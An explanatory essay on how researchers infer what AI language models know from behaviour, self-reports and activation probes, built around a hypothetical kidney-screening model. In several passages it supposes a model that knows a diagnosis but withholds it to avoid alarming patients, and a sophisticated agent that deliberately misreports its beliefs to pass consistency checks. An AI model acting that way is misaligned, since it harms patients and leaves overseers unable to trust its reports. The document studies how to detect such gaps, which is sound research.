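# Evidence for What an AI System Knows: Behaviour, Direct Reports and Internal Measurements

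## What does it mean to say that an AI system knows something?

People say that AI systems know things, and they usually mean it. They might say that a chatbot knows the capital of Germany, or that a coding assistant knew its program was broken when it reported success. The evidence for such statements comes from what a system gets right and wrong, what it says about its own beliefs, and measurements of its internal activity. How well this evidence supports them depends on how we define knowing, and philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on a definition.

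*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave several AI models patients' clinical and demographic details from a US national health survey and asked whether each patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. If a model answered "No" for a patient who had the disease, the same answer could have different explanations. The model may not have connected the patient's details with kidney disease at all. It may have estimated the chance of disease at 15 per cent but answered as though anything under 20 per cent could wait. Or it may have made the connection but learned in training to avoid alarming people. In the first case, the model didn't know. In the other two, it seems natural to say that it knew something and didn't say so.

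Whether a model gives an answer can depend on how the question is worded. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) uses a medical prompt that asks the model whether it can make a decision about the patient, and then what it would decide if it had to. The prompt includes a sample reply to show the format, which answers "No" to the first question and "Yes" to the second. A model that replied this way would withhold a diagnosis if allowed to but name the disease if required to decide, so it is not obvious whether it knew the patient had the disease.

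### What a language model computes

Most of the argument is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", both "mat" and "aardvark" get some probability. To produce a whole answer, the chatbot repeatedly picks a token, usually one with a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the kidney patient's case, the model computes one probability for "Yes" as the next word and another for "No", and a researcher with access to these numbers can read both.

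The computation between the text and the probabilities also matters. Goldstein and Levinstein describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists over many layers, each time mixing in information from earlier tokens. The temporary numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. These change with each input, while the weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same.

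Developers train a model in two main phases. They first adjust its weights until it predicts existing text well, then adjust them again towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. The first phase rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true, which is a large part of why people hesitate to say that a model "knows" something.

### From a right answer to knowledge

Suppose the model gets the next patient right. We could make several claims about the model that are stronger than "it was right" but weaker than "it knew".

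One correct output doesn't show that a model knows the answer. For example, a model that answers "No" to every question will be right whenever it is asked whether a healthy patient is ill. An early definition in the field nevertheless came close to equating knowledge with right answers. Under this definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is".

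The claim that a model carries a piece of information is about its internal states. Smoke carries information about fire in the same sense. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Others require only that the state raise the probability. By the looser standard at least, a printout of blood results can carry the information that a patient's kidneys are failing, though nobody thinks the printout believes it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts that a language model stores or encodes knowledge in this sense, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia *knew* where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

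Believing something goes beyond this, because the believer takes it to be true and relies on it. Unlike information in Dretske's strict sense, a belief can be false. On nearly every account, knowledge requires a belief that is true, and most philosophers add that it must not be true by luck.

Applying this to a program requires deciding, among other things, what counts as belief. A common proposal is that a model believes a statement if it gives the statement a high probability. Often there is also a coherence condition, which requires the model to believe what follows from the statement and not to believe anything that contradicts it. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 both when asked whether a patient has kidney disease and when asked whether the patient's kidneys are perfectly healthy. It fails the coherence condition, so on this definition it believes neither statement.

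Some philosophers, such as Crispin Sartwell, think that knowledge is simply true belief, so a model that has a true belief knows it. The more traditional definition adds justification, which is hard to specify for a language model. It might require a sound chain of reasoning in the output, or it might be enough that training drew on good medical sources. Linda Zagzebski and other virtue theorists require that the belief come from the exercise of an intellectual virtue, so a model that reached a correct diagnosis through some quirk of the patient's file would not know it. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as more basic than belief and does not define it as belief plus further conditions. His view is less helpful to an experimenter because it doesn't provide a list of conditions to test for.

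The two working conditions, confidence and coherence, both have problems. A token probability is primarily the probability of a word. "Yes" can have a low probability because "Probably" is also a likely answer, or because raters preferred cautious phrasing. The probability can also be high when there is no fact to believe. In Shanahan's example, a model will confidently complete "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Coherence is far too strong a condition if taken literally. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem, and no human does. Smolin and Wilder also point out that people contradict themselves when they turn vague beliefs into numbers and choices, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. A usable coherence condition has to allow some incoherence, but it's not clear how much.

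### Two accounts of belief

Most of these definitions include belief, so they depend on what a belief is. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, whether a system has beliefs depends on its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) write in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* that, on this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in a 2025 paper on ChatGPT that Smolin and Wilder quote, include rationality in the hypothesis. In their version, the hypothesis that the system is rational and has those particular beliefs and desires must predict its actions.

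That assumption is necessary because a belief that the patient is ill leads to a recommendation for a test only if the model also aims to detect ill patients and picks actions that serve its aims. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Because each definition depends on the other, different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce exactly the same behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) raises this difficulty, called the identification problem, for medical diagnosis.

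Lederman and Mahowald stress that, under interpretationism, very simple creatures can have beliefs, and that the view doesn't presuppose consciousness, sentience or even intelligence.

Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on this view. They took 500 cases in each of three areas, including kidney screening, and asked each model for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, plain decisions and bets. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put those other answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models did much worse. An interpretationist should count this as evidence of belief in the stronger models, at least for questions of this narrow kind. Smolin and Wilder grant that a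 sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the results show belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat on this side is instability. Small changes in wording can produce quite different behaviour from a model, which makes it hard to explain all of that behaviour by one set of beliefs and aims. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may be a separate agent with its own beliefs. The second is that the model may have one stable underlying aim, such as pleasing the user, and that its shifting answers show a gap between what it believes and what it says. But if outputs can depart from beliefs whenever that would serve the supposed aim, almost any pattern of answers fits the second reply, and it no longer predicts much.

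Representationalism, the view of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, requires a system to have a certain kind of internal state. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes it as a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause things, and plays a certain role in how the system functions. On this view, the kidney model believes that the patient is ill only if one of its internal states represents the illness and helps to produce what the model does.

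Goldstein and Levinstein's main illustration is a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The training text consisted only of lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the classifiers were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the activations might have held only a record of the moves, and the classifiers might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from that record. So the researchers edited the activations to change the board that the classifiers read there, and the model's predictions changed accordingly, showing that the model used this information to make its predictions.

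The board state may still not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent things, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, because a belief also has to guide behaviour in a stable way. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four standards for counting an inner state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods could distinguish belief from what philosophers call acceptance. For the length of a trial, for example, a barrister may accept that a client is innocent, and reason and act on that basis every day, without believing it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the setting or the stakes and see whether the attitude persists, which means observing behaviour in many circumstances. If Friedman and Duede are right, a representationalist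 can't show that a system has a belief from internal measurements alone.

The two accounts agree about most ordinary cases. They disagree about cases such as a kidney model whose activations register the disease but which answers that the disease is absent, however the question is worded and however serious a mistake would be. An interpretationist holds that the model doesn't believe the disease is present, because that belief would explain nothing further. A representationalist would ask what the registering state does. If it has no effect on anything, it is like the blood printout. If it drives some part of the model's processing, for example by triggering a cautious tone, it is at least a candidate for a belief, and the remaining question is whether it plays the right sort of role.

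### Whether to use the words at all

Shanahan urges caution about saying that a language model knows things. On Shanahan's account, a language model generates likely continuations of text. It can give "Burundi" a high probability as the next word in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour without knowing any geography. A nursery rhyme shows the difference, because a model can "know" that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" states no fact that could be known. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the larger system built around it. It at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but a simple question-answering system has none, because having a belief about the world requires being able to revise it in light of evidence from the world.

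Shanahan wrote that about the systems of 2022, and he did not rule out that a system based on a language model could qualify. The revision requirement is much easier to meet now. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write a program, test it and change their approach when the tests fail. They also give reasons for caution, including that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions and that nothing carries over from one session to the next.

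In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) put the burden of proof on those who deny that AI systems have mental states. They argue that people who talk to a chatbot at length find it coherent and informed, and would credit an unseen pen-pal with a mind on the same signs. This gives some reason to attribute mental states to the chatbot until someone produces a better explanation of the signs. They limit the argument to undemanding states, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and are far more cautious about consciousness. Human concepts of mind may also fit AI systems badly, and arguing over whether they apply may be the wrong project. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a distinct concept of machine knowledge, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention but don't pursue the option of re-engineering concepts of mind to suit language models.

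This dispute matters less for weighing evidence than one might expect. A reader who sides with Shanahan can take "the model believes the patient is ill" to mean that the model works as if it believed this. Whether the screening model was working that way when it answered "No" is still a factual question, and is just as hard to answer.

### Three kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence consists of a system's successes, errors and choices, when someone uses them to infer what the system knows. In the kidney case, it would include the "No", the model's record on other patients, and whether its answer changes when missing a case has worse consequences. Token probabilities are hard to classify, because they are numbers the model computes but also its output before the program picks a word. It is simplest to count them as behaviour.

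Internal evidence comes from measuring a model's activations or intervening on them, as in the edits to the Othello model. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Friedman and Duede give the example of a probe for truth. Researchers run a model on many sentences and label the activations from each one, using "true" for "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "false" for "Russia is smaller than Hungary". The probe is trained on these labelled activations and never receives the sentences themselves. If it then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth in those sentences. A similar probe, trained on patients with a known diagnosis, could be run on the patient whom the model missed. A positive result would be evidence that the model carried the information, but would not be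 enough to show that it believed the patient was ill.

A direct report is a system's answer to a question about what it believes, what it knows or how sure it is. Asking for one is a form of elicitation, which is any procedure meant to bring out what a system knows or believes. Reports are also behaviour. A model produces "I think there is a 70 per cent chance that this patient has kidney disease" token by token, from the same weights and after the same training as "No". But the report states a belief, whereas "No" is about what should happen to the patient, and an observer can infer a belief from it only by assuming something about what the model was aiming at. With the report, the observer doesn't need that assumption, but the report can be wrong about the patient's kidneys and also about the model. For example, a model with a trained habit of sounding moderately confident might produce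 "70 per cent" for nearly every patient it sees.

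## Is it circular to infer knowledge from behaviour?

A wrong answer shows ignorance only if the system was trying to be right. If the kidney model answered "No" because it was trying not to alarm anyone, it may still have known the diagnosis. So before treating the error as ignorance, an observer has to find out what the model was trying to do. But we usually infer what someone is trying to do by watching their actions and assuming they know what they are doing. Each inference seems to need the other's conclusion as a premise.

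Inferring knowledge from behaviour rarely causes trouble with people. If a man puts salt in his coffee, we conclude that he mistook it for sugar, because we are confident that he doesn't like salty coffee. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this reasoning in terms of a triad of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know any two, we can often make a good guess at the third. They think this works fairly well for animals too, since most of what an animal is likely to want is to feed, flee, fight or mate.

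Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. An obvious candidate is the desire to reduce training loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal aims to maximise its genetic fitness, which may be true in a sense but isn't something animals think about. An observer of a chatbot therefore often has only the action and must supply both the belief and the desire. A chatbot's actions are also mostly statements, so there is seldom any other behaviour to compare with what it says.

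### The same silence from different beliefs

Suppose the kidney model does weigh up costs. Call the cost of a false alarm c_FP and the cost of a missed case c_FN. If the model gives a patient a probability p of having the disease, raising the alarm costs it (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and staying silent costs it p × c_FN. It should raise the alarm when silence would cost more, which happens when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

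If misses are twice as bad as false alarms, this threshold is 1/3, and a model that gives a 0.3 probability that the patient is ill gives no warning. If false alarms are twice as bad as misses, the threshold is 2/3, and even a model that puts the probability at 0.6 gives no warning. So a model may give no warning whether it rates the patient as more likely healthy or more likely ill.

Observing more patients may not separate the two explanations. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), a model flags a patient when the odds of disease exceed c_FP/c_FN, which is 1/2 if misses are twice as bad as false alarms and 2 if false alarms are twice as bad as misses. Suppose we take a model with the lower threshold and multiply its odds for every patient by four. A patient at 0.3 moves to about 0.63, and a patient at 0.4 moves to about 0.73. If we also multiply the threshold by four, from 1/2 to 2, the altered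 model flags exactly the same patients as the original, however many they screen, although it assigns nearly every patient a much higher probability of disease.

Allowing for a slip rate, the chance that someone who knows an answer gets it wrong, doesn't help either, because it covers only accidental errors and a model that withholds an answer to avoid false alarms isn't doing so by accident.

### Choices fix only a product

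The same thing happens in any decision under uncertainty. In the standard theory, an agent assigns a probability p(s) to each possible state of the world s and a utility u(a, s) to each action a in that state. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over all states, so belief and utility enter the calculation only as a product.

Now choose any positive weight k(s) for each state. Change the probabilities to p(s)k(s)/K, where K is the sum of all the p(s)k(s), so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. Change the utilities to u(a, s)/k(s). The weights cancel:

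Σ [p(s)k(s)/K] × [u(a, s)/k(s)] = (1/K) × Σ p(s)u(a, s).

K is the same for every action, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. In the kidney case, a weight of 4 on illness and 1 on health multiplies the odds of illness by four and makes a miss a quarter as bad, so it goes from twice as bad as a false alarm to half as bad. Since the weights can be any positive numbers, someone who knows nothing about an agent's utilities can't rule out any probability strictly between 0 and 1, however many of the agent's choices they see.

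Economists have long known about this problem. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices among bets. He got a unique answer by assuming that a prize has the same utility whichever state of the world comes about. Robert Aumann challenged this assumption in a letter that Jacques Drèze printed in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Savage admitted the problem was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

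Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adapts the example from that correspondence. Guillain-Barré syndrome has left a man completely paralysed, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference means she thinks recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, so she gives recovery a probability of 90 per cent.

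But she loves her husband, and money is worth more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), an earlier version of the work, sets her actual belief in his recovery at 10 per cent. For her to be indifferent as before, a dollar must then be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he does not. That ratio is large, but it is consistent with her choice about the insurance.

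According to Tsakas, some theorists have held that this isn't a problem, because all the equivalent combinations predict the same bets and assuming equal value is just a convenient convention. That is reasonable if one only wants to predict bets, but Tsakas answers that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. An investor who asks a property expert where house prices are going wants to use the forecast, and doesn't much care whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, a hospital using the kidney model wants to know what probability the model assigns to the disease, so that doctors can decide what to do.

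### Explanations with no beliefs in them

So far the utilities have depended only on what the model does and whether the patient is ill. If they can also depend on what is in the patient's file, the problem gets much worse, because we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the model actually did with each file and 0 to anything else. These utilities explain its whole record perfectly without involving any belief about kidneys.

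*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* excludes this trivial explanation by letting the utility depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice. They see no observable difference between an agent whose preferences happen to track the disease through the file and an agent that has beliefs about the disease, so they count whatever carries predictive information about the disease as belief. That seems to be the right choice for someone asking about knowledge, though it settles by definition a question that some philosophers would want to keep open.

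The same trick works for sequences of decisions. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this field and its counterpart in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that one can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, but it is generally not the reward the agent was pursuing.

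Preferring simple explanations to contrived ones like these isn't enough to solve the problem. A model that has true beliefs about every patient and aims to answer correctly will give the same answers to yes-or-no questions as a model that has false beliefs about every patient and aims to answer incorrectly. The description of the second model is hardly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine a unique combination of goal and planning method. They also proved that a reasonable preference for simple combinations can't distinguish the true one from others that would serve the agent's real goal very badly. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which can't come from observation alone.

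### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers of language have faced a version of this problem. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who has to learn an unknown language just by watching its speakers and their surroundings. He concluded that no single translation is uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Donald Davidson developed the case into what he called radical interpretation, where the interpreter has to work out both what the speaker believes and what the words mean. If a woman says a certain sentence whenever it rains, she may mean "it is raining" and correctly believe that it is, or she may mean "it is dry" and mistakenly believe that it is.

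David Lewis took up the project in 1974 with an imaginary subject called Karl. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts his version with Davidson's. Davidson starts from the facts about behaviour and works out beliefs, desires and meanings together. Lewis starts from all the physical facts, which for an AI system would include its internal computations. Lewis's interpreter therefore has more evidence, and the arguments above about choices don't show that the extra facts leave the same gap.

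Davidson's interpreter starts from the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent with each other and mostly true of the things around the speaker. These assumptions rule out interpreting the woman as always wrong about the weather.

Charity is only partly circular as a way to find out what a speaker knows. It assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, but doesn't specify which ones. An interpreter could assume that the kidney model is right about most of what is in the file, such as the patient's age and blood pressure, and still discover that it doesn't know what those facts imply about kidneys. But charity can't test whether a system knows much at all. It is also harder to apply to a language model than to a person because,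 as Smith and colleagues note, a model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Since we can't take either beliefs or preferences as known, a natural approach is to estimate both at once. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that does this for an imaginary person walking around a small grid of restaurants. In one case, the person takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café. They might be avoiding a doughnut shop on the short route because they know they would give in to temptation. Or they may have wanted to eat at a noodle shop and not known it was closed.

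The program calculates how probable different possible people are given the route, where each has their own preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to act at random. The results for the noodle shop show how beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the person was confident that the shop was open, the route best fits someone who likes noodles a lot, but if they thought it was closed, how much they like noodles makes no difference. Since a single walk can't support much more than this, the program gives the plausibility of each combination rather than a single answer.

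The program's conclusions also depend on which mistakes it allows for. When the person chose doughnuts on two occasions and the café on one, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because it could explain the doughnuts as giving in to temptation. A version that didn't allow for temptation concluded that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. If the designers of such a program leave out the right explanation, the program won't find it by getting more data.

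Rawat and Rust consider an observer who watches an agent make decisions over time and tries to infer its rewards, its beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much it discounts the future. With 10 states and 3 actions, the agent's behaviour gives the observer 20 independent numbers from which to infer, by their count, 321 unknowns. Economists often close most of this gap by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption may be harmless in a study of what people want, but it is useless for finding out what they know, because it takes their beliefs to be correct from the start.

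Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a milder version of this assumption in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze drawn in text, fetching a key and opening a door. They wanted to know which moves came from wrong beliefs about the maze, which from odd preferences, and which from a failure to act on its beliefs or preferences. They estimated beliefs with probes of the model's activations, and preferences from 3,194 of its moves. But they estimated the preferences by comparing moves according to the squares they would actually lead to, which treats the model as if it knew where it was.

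That is reasonable in a maze where the whole map is in the prompt. But the estimated preferences predicted only 45 per cent of new moves, out of four options. When a move doesn't fit the estimated beliefs and preferences, the model may have failed to act on its beliefs, or the estimate of its preferences may be wrong. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway, which does look like a failure to use what it knew. However, they say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

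### Fixing the goal and varying the stakes

The most direct way to avoid circularity when inferring beliefs from behaviour is to study a situation where the goal is known. Rawat and Rust describe research in which Anderson and colleagues could estimate what professional tennis players believe about where to aim their serves, because it is safe to assume that a server wants to win the game. In a similar example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent with a known utility chooses between two treatments, and the point at which it switches from one to the other reveals its estimates of how well they work.

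With a language model, an experimenter can state the goal. We might tell the kidney model the penalties for a miss and a false alarm, then ask about the same patient in separate conversations, changing the penalties each time. Suppose it raises the alarm when the penalty for a false alarm is 1.4 times the penalty for a miss, but not when it is 1.6 times. It is then acting on odds of about 1.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.6.

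This assumes that the model adopts the penalties it has been given for errors. People in experiments usually get real money, and it is fairly safe to assume they want more of it. Yamin and colleagues consider the equivalent assumption hard to justify for a language model, which can't easily be paid. Suppose training has left the model with a bias against missing diseases, so that it treats misses as four times worse than we told it. A model that gives the patient a 0.3 probability of having the disease will then switch at the same stakes at which a model at 0.63 should. Varying the stakes doesn't reveal this, because the bias multiplies every penalty we set for a miss.

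We can still compare the model's odds for two patients, however. Suppose it switches at a cost ratio of 1.71 for one patient and 0.44 for another. If its private weight is the same for both, the weight cancels when we divide one ratio by the other, so the model gives the higher-risk patient nearly four times the odds of disease, whatever the weight is. We can therefore measure how much the difference between the patients' files changes the model's odds, even though we don't know the odds it gives either patient. A model that had never connected those details with kidney disease would switch at about the same ratio for both, so the missing odds may not matter very much if we only want to know whether the model made the connection.

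However, the weight must stay the same from file to file. If the model is more reluctant to worry patients who already seem frightened, its switching points reflect both its judgement of their kidneys and its judgement of their fear. This is a more believable version of the trivial explanation, because the utility depends on the file.

### Assuming only that the system is roughly rational

Yamin and colleagues assume that the model is a near-rational agent, without assuming any particular goal. Such an agent tends to choose actions with higher expected utility, but may choose partly at random or stay close to a default behaviour. The utility can be almost anything, provided that it depends only on the action and the patient's condition. Even these weak assumptions have consequences that an experimenter can check, for instance by comparing the probabilities a model states with the decisions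 it makes.

A model that fails such a check can't be a near-rational agent holding the stated belief. Passing shows only that the model behaves, on the cases tested, like some near-rational agent with that belief, and Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. The assumption of near-rationality can also be wrong, and the model's behaviour may not reveal the error, as the always-mistaken model with the perverse aim illustrates.

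### Asking about something the agent doesn't care about

Tsakas proposes a cleverer method, which does not change the agent's feelings about the original question. In the earlier example, the paralysed man might join a trial of a promising new drug. His wife would know that he had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but she would not know which treatment, which Tsakas calls a proxy, he got. She cares very much whether her husband recovers, but once that is settled, she has no reason to care which treatment he had.

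We now offer her bets on the treatment, some of which count only if he recovers and others only if he stays paralysed. Within each group, money is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, so her choices reveal her probabilities in the ordinary way. Suppose they show that, if he recovers, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he had the drug, and that, if he stays paralysed, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. Let r be her overall probability that he recovers. The two figures have to average out to the known 50 per cent:

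0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50, so r = 0.25.

Multiplying out gives her probability for each combination.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The 25 per cent includes the hope she places in the drug. The placebo row shows what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial, because a placebo shouldn't change his chances. In that row, recovery has 0.05 out of 0.50, or 10 per cent. If we had assumed that money had the same value to her in both outcomes, we would have got 90 per cent.

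The method still requires assumptions. The wife must be indifferent to the treatment itself once she knows how her husband is, believe the stated 50 per cent, and think that the placebo does nothing. Her choices can't confirm any of these, although they might sometimes show that one is false. She must also think that the drug makes some difference. If it made none, the 80 and 40 per cent would both be 50, and any value of r would fit. Her choices can test this last condition, provided that she really is indifferent to the treatment itself. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher who can't defend an assumption about the variable of interest looks for another variable about which a similar assumption is easier to defend.

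Tsakas designed the method for people, but something like it should be possible with a language model. One of his other proxies is a prediction from a doctor who is either an expert or a charlatan. For the kidney model, we could invent a laboratory report that came either from a working machine or from a broken one that prints random results. We could then ask the model which machine produced the report, first supposing that the patient is ill and then supposing that the patient is healthy. A reluctance to alarm people should have little influence on the answers, since the questions already stipulate whether the patient is ill. The model would still have to believe what we told it about the machines, take the bets seriously and handle conditional probabilities consistently, which may be hard for some models.

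### Testing predictions on new cases

Explanations that fit an system's past behaviour equally well may predict different behaviour in future. The two kidney models that flagged the same patients gave different probabilities for one of those patients, 0.3 and 0.63. If misses and false alarms are now equally bad, the threshold for both models is 1/2, and only the second will flag that patient. Rawat and Rust similarly point out that rewards that explain an agent's behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. Using new behaviour to choose between explanations works only if the right things stay fixed. In the kidney example, the model has to adopt the new weighting of errors and keep its old beliefs, and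 if it does something unexpected, we may not know which of these it failed to do.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an observer can predict from an AI's behaviour under favourable assumptions. They assumed that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, that the AI picks the action it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. In one example, the AI chooses between two treatments. It knows that in ordinary patients, treatment A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and treatment B 40 per cent. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

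An observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. The AI may have a picture of the causes in which A would now succeed 80 per cent of the time and B only 20, but the same observations also fit a picture in which A would succeed 40 per cent of the time and B 80. The observations still narrow A's advantage, as the AI sees it, to between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases, especially when the new condition was already common in the old data, an observer can definitely rule out some choices.

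We can infer even more from more varied observations. *Math for AI safety* describes the ideal case, in which an agent with a known utility acts optimally. By observing how its choices change under enough different interventions on its environment, an experimenter can identify exactly what it believes about everything that affects that utility. Real systems fall short of this ideal, but the result shows that the gap between what behaviour reveals and what a system believes can be closed in principle. How much of it closes in practice depends on what the experimenter can change and safely assume.

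### Vicious circle or ordinary underdetermination?

If we know only that two numbers multiply to 12, we need another fact to identify them. Needing that fact isn't circular, but it would be circular to decide that one number is probably 4, work out that the other must be 3, and then offer the 3 as evidence for the 4.

People do reason in a circle about AI systems. Someone might argue that a model wasn't hiding anything because it didn't know the answer, and that it didn't know the answer because it got the question wrong and wasn't hiding anything. This argument supports neither claim, because each relies on the other. But an observer who has a separate reason to think the model was trying to answer correctly, such as a record of what its training rewarded, can conclude that it didn't know without arguing in a circle. The conclusion depends on an assumption that may be false, but that is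 true of most measurements. On this evidence, inferring knowledge from behaviour is a problem of ordinary underdetermination, though an unusually bad one for language models because the assumptions about goals that we rely on with people and animals are much weaker for them.

The circularity affects successes and failures differently. If a model's answers closely follow the true diagnoses across many new patients, something in it must carry information about the disease, whatever its goals are. Even a model that is always wrong on purpose needs that information to avoid the right answers. Carrying the information may not amount to belief or knowledge. Failures are harder to interpret without knowing the model's goals. A model that recognises kidney disease in frightened patients but doesn't report it could give the same answer to every file as a model that can't recognise it in those patients.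 To tell them apart, we would have to change the reasons a model might have for withholding the diagnosis, or find evidence about its goals that doesn't come from those answers.

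## What do right and wrong answers show about knowledge?

People usually want test scores to show more than that a system carries information about a subject, but the further conclusions they draw can be false. A model might pass a medical exam without understanding kidney disease, just as a student can get answers right by cheating. It might also recommend the wrong treatment despite knowing the right one, as a student who knows the answers can get them wrong by panicking.

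Cognitive scientists describe such cases as gaps between competence and performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. On one common definition, which the psychologist Chaz Firestone used in 2020, competence is the knowledge inside a system that underlies an ability, and performance is what an observer sees when the system uses it. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) rewords the definition so that it doesn't assume language models know anything. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

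They also complain that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it really has the competence, but when it does badly, few ask whether something got in the way. Psychologists are more willing to consider that possibility when people make mistakes. In the "Moses illusion", which Grzankowski and colleagues mention, people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" readily answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, but nobody concludes from this that they don't know the story.

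### Guesses and slips

A simple model from educational testing allows for misleading answers by using two rates. The guess rate, g, is the chance that someone who doesn't know an answer gets it right. The slip rate, s, is the chance that someone who knows it gets it wrong.

Suppose we ask the kidney model a question with four options, so that g is 0.25, and suppose that s is 0.1. Before seeing its answer, we think it is as likely as not to know. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it knows, given a right answer, is

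(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.575 ≈ 0.78.

Given a wrong answer, it is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.425 ≈ 0.12.

The wrong answer is strong evidence of ignorance here only because we assumed that slips are rare. If the wording of the question often leads the model to answer wrongly even when it knows the answer, the slip rate might be 0.6, and a wrong answer would then be very weak evidence of ignorance.

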